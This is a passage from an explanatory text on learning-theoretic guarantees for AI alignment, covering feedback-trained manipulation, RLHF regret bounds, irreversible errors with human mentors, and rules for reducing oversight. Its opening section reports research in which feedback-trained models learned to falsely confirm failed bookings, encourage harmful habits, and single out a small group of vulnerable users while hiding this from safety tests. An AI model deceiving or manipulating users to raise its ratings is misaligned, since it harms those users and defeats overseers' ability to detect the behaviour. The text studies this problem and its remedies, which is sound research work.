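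An AI trained on ratings can raise its score by serving people better or by influencing how they rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied cases where influencing the ratings is easier. They repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, labelled the best-rated conversations good and the worst-rated ones bad, and trained the model to make the good ones more likely.

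One of their four settings resembles the travel assistant. A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tend to give a poor rating if the assistant admits the problem. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the trip was a good idea, or act as if it had never tried to book. In the other settings, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted approval, played down the dangers of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political views. The original model had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

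Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy-style setting easy to influence. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and harmed them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users are easily influenced, and encouraging a bad habit raises the rating by 1 with them and lowers it by 1 with everyone else. If a model treats all users alike, encouraging the habit would lower its average rating by 0.96, so it would learn not to. But a model that can tell the two groups apart gains by encouraging the habit only in the 2%, who are harmed. Information about users usually helps an AI learn their preferences, but it also makes this kind of targeting possible.

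Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after the harmful training.

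These experiments used no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They describe one setting, in which harmful choices lead to good short-term experiences and higher ratings, as unrealistic. The results show that a small group of users can be enough for a model to learn to manipulate people, but not how often a deployed model would learn this. The effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

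### When lower regret means more harm

Regret depends on how we measure loss. Suppose a travel assistant attempts 1,000 bookings and 100 fail. If it admits a failure, the traveller rates it 0 but can book elsewhere in time. If it falsely confirms the booking, the traveller rates it 1 but later finds no seat, which leaves them 0.8 worse off than if they had known the truth.

| Assistant's policy | Regret measured by ratings | Regret measured by real interests |
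|---|---|---|
| Admits every failure | 100 | 0 |
| Confirms every booking | 0 | 80 |

A regret bound on the ratings would make matters worse. If it limited total regret to 10, and each admitted failure added 1, the assistant could admit at most ten failed bookings and would have to lie about any others. An algorithm with a tighter bound would have to start lying sooner. The theorem would still be correct, but it would limit losses in ratings rather than users' actual losses.

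This case violates the assumption that feedback reflects the person's own preferences over what actually happened. One response is to collect ratings later, when the traveller knows whether the seat exists. Liang and colleagues mention a related method, hindsight simulation, in which people judge an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Later ratings can reflect lies that the person has since discovered, but not harms that the person never connects with the AI. Training for long-term satisfaction could also reward an AI for gradually changing what satisfies people.

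### Is any guarantee small enough to use?

Even if the ratings reflect what people want, a guarantee can be vacuous, meaning that its bound is no lower than the loss from always choosing the worst action. Whether a guarantee for a language model is vacuous depends mainly on how much of the model has to learn.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a reward model to people's comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. In the online version, new comparisons keep arriving, so refitting the reward model to the whole history takes longer each time. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using each comparison once, then discarding it.

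They take a trained network, freeze it, and use the outputs of its last layer as features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θ to be learned. A matrix *H* records how much the comparisons so far have revealed about each direction. When a user compares two answers, let *z* be the difference between their features, and let *p* be the probability, according to the Bradley–Terry model with the current weights, that the user prefers the first. Let *y* be 1 if the user does prefer it and 0 otherwise. In outline, the update is

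θ_new = θ − η · *H*⁻¹(*p* − *y*)*z*,

where η sets the step size and *H* already includes a contribution from the new comparison. Surprising answers move the weights furthest. If *p* is 0.9, a user who picks the second answer moves them nine times as far as one who picks the first.

During deployment, the system shows each user two answers. The first has the highest estimated reward. The second is chosen for a high estimated reward plus a bonus for differing from the first in directions about which *H* contains little information. Regret is the average shortfall of the two answers, so showing a poor answer just to learn adds to it. With high probability, total regret is at most of order *d*√(κ*T*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number κ is large when some comparisons are so one-sided that the user's choice reveals almost nothing.

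The experiments used last-layer features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where *d* was 4,096. With 6,400 comparisons chosen by the algorithm, the new method was over three times as fast as refitting and about as accurate on held-out comparisons.

| Base model | Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refitting | 69.8% | 4,982 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 seconds |
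| Qwen2.5-7B | Refitting | 67.3% | 4,701 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One pass | 67.1% | 1,325 seconds |

Li and colleagues simulated deployment by splitting a set of prompts into 20 successive batches. A small language model wrote 64 answers to choose from, and a separate reward model acted as the user. Their method of choosing two answers earned a higher cumulative reward than choosing two at random, the best two, or the best and the worst. To save computation, they approximated both the matrix and the bonus, so the theorem does not strictly cover the system they ran.

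The theorem would not have given a useful limit anyway. Li and colleagues measured κ at about 172, so the bound without its constants and logarithms, *d*√(κ*T*), is about 53,700√*T*. The same κ implies that two answers can differ in reward by at most about 5.1, so always giving the worst answer would lose no more than 5.1*T*. The bound falls below 5.1*T* only after about 109 million comparisons, which would take someone making 50 a day about 6,000 years. Including the constants from the proof raises the number of comparisons into the trillions.

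The bound of Gupta and colleagues is much smaller. For 4,096 features, the total loss calculated earlier is at most 816, equivalent to about 408 of the worst possible choices. This bound is informative for an assistant with thousands of users if they all share the same preferences, or for one person who uses it for many years. But it requires users' choices to be at least as good as the AI's own, whereas Li and colleagues allow noisy comparisons.

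It also requires realizability, which can hold only approximately here. A frozen last layer contains features that were useful in earlier training, and there may be no weighted sum of them that matches a particular person's wishes. The accuracies of around 70% do not measure this gap, because they also reflect noise and limited training. The labels for these comparisons came from GPT-4's ratings of the answers, so the results do not show how well the features fit a human user.

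In the extension to imperfect choices, the limit on total loss rises from 816 to about 30,800 if a user's choices over a million tasks fall short of the best by 0.01 on average, as measured by the weights that best fit those choices. That is still only 0.03 per task, on a scale where the worst loss is 2. With an average shortfall of two thirds, the limit would be no lower than the worst possible loss, so it would guarantee nothing. However, these rough figures measure loss by the fitted weights, so a user who consistently rewards flattery can produce a small shortfall and a reassuringly low limit.

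None of this covers a model whose features change as it trains. Li and colleagues leave that case for future work. The covering bound applies to a whole network but is far too large to be useful, as the billion-parameter example showed. A developer who wants a usable bound today has to freeze the network, learn a few thousand weights or fewer, and make sure the system acts on them.

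## Errors that cannot be undone, and asking a human first

Suppose the traveller has a severe nut allergy and the assistant also orders in-flight meals. With ten considerations and a tolerance of 0.1, the centroid method makes at most 80 mistakes over any number of tasks. If each mistake has a 1% chance of killing the traveller, the chance of surviving all 80 is about 45%. The earlier proofs also require someone to correct the assistant after a mistake, and the traveller cannot do this if the mistake is fatal.

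A finite number of mistakes is reassuring only if no single one does much harm (see "Staged release and the number of decisions made before a correction"). Otherwise, the AI has to learn which actions are dangerous without trying them. It can do this by asking a human first, but then the human's time and errors limit what anyone can guarantee.

### Why trial and error fails

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. An agent has two actions. In one possible world, the first action earns a reward of 1 in every round, and the second leads to a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is always 0. In another possible world, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in when it first chooses, so in at least one of them it enters the trap with a probability of at least one half. Over a million rounds, that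 is an expected loss of about 500,000. A better algorithm would not help, because the agent can only learn which action is safe by risking the trap.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming there are no traps or that something resets the agent after each episode. Other work allows traps but judges the agent only against the options still available, as in the earlier example of the traveller stranded at midnight. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the two-action example "Heaven or Hell" and point out that an agent in Hell counts as successful by this measure. Kosoy notes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

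Alternatively, the AI can propose actions without carrying them out. Researchers on an online alignment forum analysed a learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, while an opponent sets each option's reward and its probability of catastrophe. In some rounds, the learner submits its choice for inspection and finds out the exact reward and risk, but earns nothing.

If a catastrophe counts as 10²⁰ times worse than an ordinary loss, standard regret bounds grow by about the same factor. The forum method therefore caps the penalty in the learner's calculations. It inspects riskier choices more often, and always inspects those whose risk exceeds the cap. Regret and the number of inspections over *T* rounds are then both of order *T*^(5/6), or about 100,000 in a million rounds, however bad the catastrophe is. But the method works only if the learner has reasonable estimates of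 the risks in advance, at least one option is always safe, and the inspector can measure tiny probabilities. A human reviewer fails the last condition, because someone who can recognise a dangerous meal still cannot tell a risk of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻¹⁰.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the AI sees an input on each task, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks a human mentor, who only has to show what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that task, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs from all the tasks gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

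Small shortfalls lower a product much more than they lower an average. If the payoff is 0.999 on each of 1,000 tasks, the average shortfall is only 0.001, but the product, which is the chance of getting through all the tasks, is 37%. The regret is the mentor's product minus the AI's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as *T* grows. In earlier sections, a total loss of 128 over any number of tasks was a good result, but here the added risks must sum to much less than 1.

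The AI never observes a payoff, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 tasks has about a 0.005% chance of completing a million tasks without one. Compared with that mentor, an AI that was certain to fail would have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for them.

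### Why occasional questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove an impossibility theorem. If the AI asks the mentor on a vanishing share of tasks and nothing limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

A hypothetical AI that chooses between two drugs based on a blood reading between 0 and 1 illustrates the proof. The opponent divides this range into many equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which drug is safe there. The safe drug has a payoff of 1. The other is harmless at the edges of the section and becomes slightly dangerous towards the middle. Because both drugs are safe at the edges, the opponent can toss a separate coin for each section without creating a sudden jump in risk. The AI therefore learns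 nothing about one section from a doctor's answer about another.

Now suppose a million patients arrive with evenly spread readings, and the AI is allowed 10,000 queries, or 1% of tasks. The opponent uses 20,000 sections. The AI can ask about at most half of them, so it has to guess for about 500,000 patients and chooses the wrong drug for about 250,000. If the risk changes at most as fast as the reading, a wrong choice has an average risk of 1 in 80,000. The AI therefore has about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the doctor always avoids it.

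The best number of sections for the opponent lies between the number of queries and the number of tasks. If there were only 10,000 sections, the AI could ask once in each. If there were a million, the sections would be so narrow that even an AI that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the AI asks about only 0.1% of patients, 2,000 sections reduce the AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than one in ten trillion.

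The patients in this proof arrive at random, and the theorem holds even if the AI knows every reading in advance. The difficulty comes from the mentor's policy, which can have more and more sections as *T* grows.

### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The positive result of Plaut and colleagues needs two assumptions. The first is local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If the mentor takes action *a* for input *x* and action *a*′ for input *x*′, then

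|μ(*x*, *a*) − μ(*x*, *a*′)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *x*′|,

where μ is the payoff, |*x* − *x*′| is the distance between the inputs, and *L* is a constant. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps just above 3 mm, size in millimetres is the wrong measure of similarity, and the assumption requires a description in which these two spots are far apart.

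The drug example satisfies local generalization, so local generalization is not enough by itself. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the AI knows and is not too complex. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed. This rules out a mentor whose policy has ever more sections.

The algorithm combines the second assumption with a check based on the first. It uses Hedge, a standard online learning method that gives every candidate policy a weight.

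1. The AI makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, with equal weights.
2. On each task, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability *p*. If it asks, it lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks up the action that policy proposes.
4. It searches its memory for the most similar input on which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is greater than *r*, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

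The proposed action may still be wrong, but the mentor took it for some input within distance *r*, so by local generalization it lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* · *r*. Hedge limits how often such errors happen, and the total added risk is at most the number of errors times *L* · *r*. This bound holds because the gap between the two products is at most the sum of the gaps on individual tasks, provided no AI action is safer than the mentor's.

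With *n* input dimensions, the regret is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the share of tasks with a query is of order *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)), ignoring logarithms. Both go to zero as *T* grows, but much more slowly when *n* is large. The table shows both for a million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, with inputs at most 1 apart and *L* = 1.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance that counts as familiar, *r* | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
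| Errors | 100 | 2 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Random queries | 100,000 (10%) | 720,000 (72%) |
| Queries about unfamiliar inputs | 10,000 | 518,000 |

In one dimension, the AI makes about 100 errors, but none of them is very dangerous. In ten dimensions, it would run out of mentor time if it treated only very close inputs as familiar, so it has to treat an input as familiar even when it is more than a quarter of the range away from one it has seen. It makes only about two errors, but each can add 27 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The bound on the two kinds of query adds up to more than a million, so it does not rule out asking the mentor about every task. Matching the one-dimensional figures in ten dimensions would take 10⁴² tasks.

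Even the one-dimensional figures are optimistic, because the regret bound also includes a factor of log *T*, which is about 14 here and raises 0.01 to 0.14. At one minute per query, the mentor would need about 1,670 hours to answer 100,000 queries, which is most of a working year. In ten dimensions, the random queries alone would take 12,000 hours.

Realistic inputs usually take far more than ten numbers to describe. With the 4,096 features of the language models discussed earlier, the same formulas give queries on 99.9% of tasks and a regret of 0.998. The number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so almost every input is unlike all the earlier ones.

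However, the relevant dimension is that of a description in which local generalization holds, and the algorithm needs only the distances between inputs in that description. If two numbers captured every difference relevant to safety, the regret would be about 0.06 and the AI would ask on 25% of tasks. To find those two numbers, a developer would need to know in advance which differences between patients matter. Plaut and colleagues compare the distance check to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Other learners do not use distances and instead decline to answer when their remaining candidates disagree (see "When a record of errors justifies less oversight").

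It is still unknown whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent chooses every input exactly. Plaut and colleagues show that it is enough for some classes whose Littlestone dimension is infinite.

### When an action changes every later task

An assistant must do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe, since one that never booked anything would be perfectly safe. Some irreversible errors also cause damage slowly by leaving people in a worse position for every later task. Plaut and colleagues therefore extended the model to an AI that must earn rewards in a world that its own actions change. They measure the AI's regret by running the mentor and the AI separately from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the AI reaches Hell, the AI's regret is *T* − 1.

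The proof splits the regret into how much worse the AI's situations are than the mentor's, and how much worse the AI's actions are in the situations it has reached. It connects to the catastrophe model because that model's payoff can represent a different kind of risk, the chance that an action sends the AI somewhere the mentor's action would not have sent it.

Let *R* be the bound on the sum of these risks over all tasks. On any given task, the AI's probability of being in any particular set of situations differs from the mentor's by at most *R*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse situations reduces total reward by at most *R* · *T*. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, taking worse actions reduces it by at most another *R*. The total regret is therefore at most (*T* + 1) · *R*. Because *R* shrinks as *T* grows, the average regret goes to zero. This means that an algorithm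 that keeps people safe in the first model can be used without changes in this one and obtain nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The average regret and the share of tasks on which the AI queries a human are now both of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). For a million tasks, this gives an average regret of 0.03 and queries on 3% of tasks in one dimension, and 0.53 and 53% in ten. The AI asks less than in the previous table because Plaut and colleagues set the query probability and the familiarity distance differently, but this also raises the bound on the added risk of catastrophe, from 0.01 to 0.03 in one dimension.

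To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of possible situations with no resets. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded mentor decisions could greatly reduce the number of queries. The guarantee compares the AI only with the mentor, so it gives no reason to expect the AI to do better.

### Delegating to an advisor

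Bayesian agents decide when to ask without measuring how similar two inputs are. They start with a list of hypotheses about the world, give each a prior probability, and update these probabilities as evidence arrives.

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions and how a human advisor behaves. At regular intervals, the AI picks a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, the AI checks every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the AI delegates the decision to the advisor.

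This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, and one of those hypotheses is true, then the action is safe. The advisor must also have some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action, but can otherwise perform badly. The AI can therefore learn to do better than the advisor.

The regret is of order *H*^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order *H*^(1/4), where the horizon *H* is roughly the number of rounds the AI plans ahead. For a horizon of a million rounds, this gives a regret of about 0.03 per round and about 32 delegations. But these figures leave out a factor of *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and the regret bound is useful only when the horizon exceeds 10¹² rounds.

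The analysis also assumes a finite number of possible situations. Plaut and colleagues point out that an AI could then eventually ask about every one, whereas real situations never repeat exactly.

The version closest to preference learning is *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which only the advisor knows the reward function. It requires a better advisor, one who picks the best action more often than any other action. In a simple example with *T* rounds, the AI delegates on the order of *T*^(2/3) of them to the advisor, or about 10,000 in a million. If the advisor makes a fatal choice once in 100,000 decisions, the delegated rounds carry about a 10% chance of catastrophe, even if the AI never makes an error.

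### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid catastrophes nobody has described to it. The agent ranks its models of the world by current probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. It asks its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, or when every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

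Suppose an event has never happened, such as the assistant ordering a meal with nuts. One of the agent's models is a copy of the true model, except that all rewards are zero after that event. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the copy's probability remains a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the copy into account. A plan to order nuts then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks a human.

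The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* · *w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true model. If *w* is one in a million and *c* is 0.01, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of at least 99.99999999%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. If it reaches one half, a β of 99.995% is enough.

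The theorem does not require anyone to define a bad event, so it also applies to good ones. There is also an altered copy of the world in which all rewards stop when the traveller first flies through Oslo. A very pessimistic agent will probably never book that route before the mentor does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it querying the mentor goes to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, because traps make regret bounds impossible in a setting this general. The agent's list of models can include roughly every world that a computer could simulate, so the agent cannot be run in practice. As a result, no one can calculate how many queries it would make in a million tasks.

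A cautious Bayesian oracle can use the same mathematics to check actions proposed by a different AI. Bengio and colleagues have studied the bounds on harm that such an oracle can compute. A simple version follows from an inequality in Cohen and Hutter's proof. With 99% probability, the true model's current probability never falls to a hundredth of its prior. The oracle can therefore keep every model whose probability is still above a hundredth of its prior and report the highest risk that any of them assigns to the action.

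Suppose the oracle starts with 1,000 equally likely models. Later, one of them has a probability of 0.002% but implies a 30% chance that a meal is harmful, while the others imply no risk. The average risk is 0.0006%, but the oracle reports 30% and blocks the meal. The oracle can block many harmless actions this way. It also needs a definition of harm, which the pessimistic agent does not. The small risks it permits still add up over many actions.

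### If the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees depend on some form of realizability and on a safe mentor.

| Approach | What must be on the AI's list | What the mentor must do | Bound for a finite number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about unfamiliar inputs | The mentor's policy | Almost always avoid catastrophe | Yes, but weak in many dimensions |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The true world and the advisor's behaviour | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Yes, for finitely many situations |
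| Pessimistic agent | The true world and the mentor's policy | Avoid the catastrophe in question | None on performance |

The Bayesian methods assume that the true model has positive prior probability. If the true model is missing, the agent can become confident in a false one, and the worst case among the models it considers may be much better than reality. Cohen and Hutter can make their list of models broad enough for this assumption to be almost harmless, but then the result cannot be computed. A list short enough to compute with will probably leave out the true model.

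The familiarity check fails more gradually. If the mentor's policy is not in the assumed class, Hedge may make any number of errors, but the check still limits the added risk of each one to *L* · *r* if local generalization holds. In the one-dimensional example, this limit is 0.0001 per task, which is useful for a single decision. Over a million tasks, however, such risks could still make a catastrophe almost certain.

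Forum discussions of delegative learning describe a dangerous intermediate stage, in which an AI can already cause a catastrophe but cannot yet model people well enough to know that it should not. A much weaker AI could do little damage, and a much stronger one might satisfy the assumptions of the proofs. The proposed remedy is a second guarantee that running the AI will not leave people much worse off than a default policy known to be fairly safe. This guarantee should hold even when the AI's model of the user is wrong.

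Under this test, an AI is dangerous if stopping it at some later moment, and making the best possible decisions from then on, would leave people worse off than if the AI had followed the default policy up to that moment. The test therefore counts lost opportunities as well as immediate damage. An AI that understands very little can pass by following the default. It is less clear that a useful AI can pass, especially if it relies on what people tell it. Even if it predicts a user's answer correctly, it can never be certain that a good counterargument would not change that answer.

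The mentor's reliability becomes more important as the number of queries grows, and a mentor is unlikely to become more careful after reviewing cases for most of a year. The mentor chooses the action in all the methods in the table. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who instead only watches and intervenes may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor to carry out. A doctor who would never prescribe a fatal combination of drugs might still approve it if an AI proposed the drugs one at a time.

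## When a record of errors justifies less oversight

A developer who relies on a mistake bound may have to keep reviewing an assistant's work indefinitely. If the assistant can make at most 80 mistakes, the developer could stop reviewing after the 80th, but those mistakes can happen at any time, and the bound holds only while someone keeps correcting them. Other rules can justify less review, but they require more questions or stronger assumptions about future tasks.

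### Waiting for the last mistake

With ten considerations and a tolerance of 0.1, the centroid method makes at most 80 mistakes. If the developer has counted 30, up to 50 may remain, however long the AI then goes without a mistake. An opponent can force 30 mistakes in this setting, but nobody has shown that it can force 80, so a developer who waits for the eightieth mistake might wait forever.

The volume of the candidate set gives a somewhat tighter limit on the remaining mistakes, because the original bound assumes that each correction removes the smallest possible share of that volume, about 37%. If the first 30 corrections each removed half, at most 35 mistakes remain instead of 50.

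When review ends, the assistant also stops learning. After the traveller in the earlier example moved abroad, three corrections taught the assistant about overnight flights. Without review, it would have kept making the first of those mistakes. At a loss of 0.4 per trip and 50 such trips a year, the loss would be 20 a year, with no limit on the total.

Helmbold and Panizza (1997) prove a general version of this in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*. Suppose there are *N* candidates and the AI learns the right answer only when it asks. The opponent repeats a question whose answer is "yes" under one candidate and "no" under all the others. If the AI is certain to ask eventually, the opponent makes "no" the right answer, which eliminates only that one candidate, and moves on to the next. If there is any chance that the AI never asks, the opponent makes "yes" the right answer, and the expected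 number of mistakes has no limit. An AI that follows the majority therefore has to be willing to ask up to *N* − 1 times, or 1,023 times for 1,024 candidates.

Amin and colleagues propose ending human supervision once the AI has identified the person's weights. They acknowledge that the AI cannot ensure it will identify them when it does not choose the tasks. A record without errors does not show that the AI has identified the weights.

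### Certifying one task at a time

The AI may know enough to handle today's task even if it has not identified all the weights. It can check this by computing the worst shortfall of its chosen action *x* under any remaining candidate θ, compared with any alternative *x*′:

worst shortfall = max (θ + R) · (*x*′ − *x*).

If this is at most ε, the AI can act alone. Otherwise it queries the mentor. When the candidate set consists of weight vectors bounded by flat cuts, the check requires solving one linear program for each alternative, which a computer can do quickly.

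In the same example, such a certificate would have let the assistant book domestic trips without review after its ninth mistake. On the first trip abroad, the assistant would have asked instead of making a mistake. The certificate needs no assumption about which tasks come next.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the general framework, known as KWIK. A KWIK learner must be accurate whenever it answers, but it may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and it sees the correct answer each time it does. The paper gives the example of an agent that looks for the lowest-cost route among several and sees only the costs of the roads it uses. The agent tries a route that costs 13 and fits plausible weights to what it has seen. Those weights predict a cost of 14 for another route that actually costs 12, so the agent takes the first route forever. A KWIK learner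 would notice that its data do not determine the cost of one road on the other route, and would try that route.

In that example the agent sees exact costs, so with *d* unknown weights it needs at most *d* such trials. Yes/no answers give much less information. With a finite list of candidates, the simplest KWIK learner asks whenever any two remaining candidates disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one, so with 1,024 candidates it asks at most 1,023 times, while the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes. The worst case can occur even when the preferences are easy to learn by trial and error. For the traveller who would accept only one of 1,024 itineraries, a learner that always guesses "no" makes one mistake, but a KWIK learner may have to ask 1,023 times.

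Real-valued weights can require just as many queries. Suppose there are ten considerations with weights between −1 and 1, which gives 1,024 extreme travellers whose weights are all 1 or −1. For each of them, an opponent can set the known goal R so that this traveller prefers the first of two itineraries by 0.15, while the other 1,023 prefer the second. Because 0.15 exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, the AI cannot certify the second itinerary while that traveller is still a candidate. If the person always chooses the second, each query rules out only one extreme traveller, and the AI asks 1,024 times. With 20 considerations, it asks more than a million times, while the centroid method makes at most 161 mistakes.

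#### Allowing a few mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that tolerating even one mistake greatly reduces the number of queries. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, and the AI follows the majority when fewer than 32 candidates disagree with it and asks otherwise. Each query then eliminates at least 32 candidates, so the AI asks at most 32 times before its first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and from then on the AI asks whenever they disagree. The total is fewer than 64 queries, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about 45.

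The problem resembles a well-known puzzle in which someone with two eggs must find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake. With *k* mistakes allowed and *N* candidates, the limit is (*k* + 1) · *N*^(1/(*k*+1)) queries.

| Mistakes allowed | Most queries needed for 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
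| 10 | 0 |

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where a mistake is infinitely bad and a query is not. If a mistake is only finitely bad, a developer can use the table to choose how many to allow. Allowing no mistakes instead of one takes up to 978 more queries, so judged by these worst cases, it is worthwhile only if a mistake is worse than 978 queries.

These limits hold for any list of 1,024 candidates, but some lists need far fewer queries. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the exact optimum for each list. Its mistake trees also specify which answer the opponent gives if the AI asks. For the traveller with four possible limits on a direct flight, the AI makes at most two mistakes if it never asks, or needs at most three queries to avoid all mistakes.

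The trade depends on mistakes being discovered. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that work on this version of KWIK requires feedback on every task, whether or not the AI asked. Users will tell an assistant that it booked the wrong city, but they may not notice that it regularly overpays by a little. Without that feedback, the assistant can repeat its one permitted mistake indefinitely.

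Certificates also depend on realizability, the assumption that one of the candidates matches the person's preferences. If the traveller cares about emissions and no candidate includes them, all the candidates can agree on the wrong flight, and the AI will not ask. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a person whose answers differ from the best candidate's on up to *l* tasks. For some candidate lists, any learner that asks only a finite number of questions can be forced to make at least *l* mistakes.

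### A stopping rule for tasks of the same kind

If every task is drawn independently from the same distribution, a run without mistakes is evidence about the AI's future performance. The rule below stops when one version of the AI has handled enough tasks in a row without a mistake. It bounds the mistake rate *p*, the share of tasks on which the loss exceeds ε, so a developer has to choose both ε and the highest acceptable *p*.

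The learner must change only after a mistake. Kanade's *Mistake-Bounded Learning* shows that any learner with a mistake bound can meet this requirement and keep the same bound. If it updates only on the tasks it gets wrong, the underlying algorithm in effect runs on a shorter sequence made up entirely of its mistakes, and the bound applies to that sequence too.

With a mistake bound of *M*, the AI therefore goes through at most *M* + 1 versions. The developer reviews every task and ends review once a single version has survived

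*k* = (1/*p*) · ln((*M* + 1)/δ)

tasks in a row. The probability that this rule approves a version with a mistake rate above *p* is then at most δ.

The proof starts with any version whose mistake rate is above *p*. The probability that it completes *k* independent tasks without a mistake is less than (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is at most e^(−*pk*) = δ/(*M* + 1). There are at most *M* + 1 versions, so the probability that at least one version with a mistake rate above *p* does this is at most (*M* + 1) · δ/(*M* + 1) = δ.

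For *M* = 80, a mistake rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, the rule requires 100 × ln(1,620), or 739, consecutive tasks without a mistake. The count restarts after each mistake. Because the AI can make at most 80 mistakes, review ends after at most 81 × 739 = 59,859 tasks.

That total is pessimistic. *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning* (Gretta and Price, 2023) proves that unless δ is extremely small, the rule very probably needs only on the order of *M*/*p* tasks, which is 8,000 here before constants. It needs fewer tasks because bad versions fail quickly and good ones usually pass. A version that errs on 5% of tasks makes its first error after about 20 tasks on average, while one that errs once in 2,000 tasks has a 69% chance of completing all 739 without an error. An older method by Littlestone also needs on the order of *M*/*p* tasks, but it stores every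 version and then tests them all on new tasks.

A traveller who takes 50 trips a year would need almost 15 years to take 739. The rule suits an assistant that handles many similar requests, such as one that classifies a whole company's expenses under a single policy.

A version that passes the test can still make mistakes. If its error rate is 1%, it makes about 80 mistakes in its next 8,000 tasks, as many as the original bound allowed over all time, and without corrections it continues at that rate. Stricter standards require proportionally more clean tasks. For an error so harmful that it can be allowed only once in a million tasks, the same formula requires 7.39 million clean tasks.

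The tasks after approval must also come from the same distribution as the test tasks. Passing a test on domestic trips would not show how well the assistant handles overnight flights.

#### When no mistake bound is known

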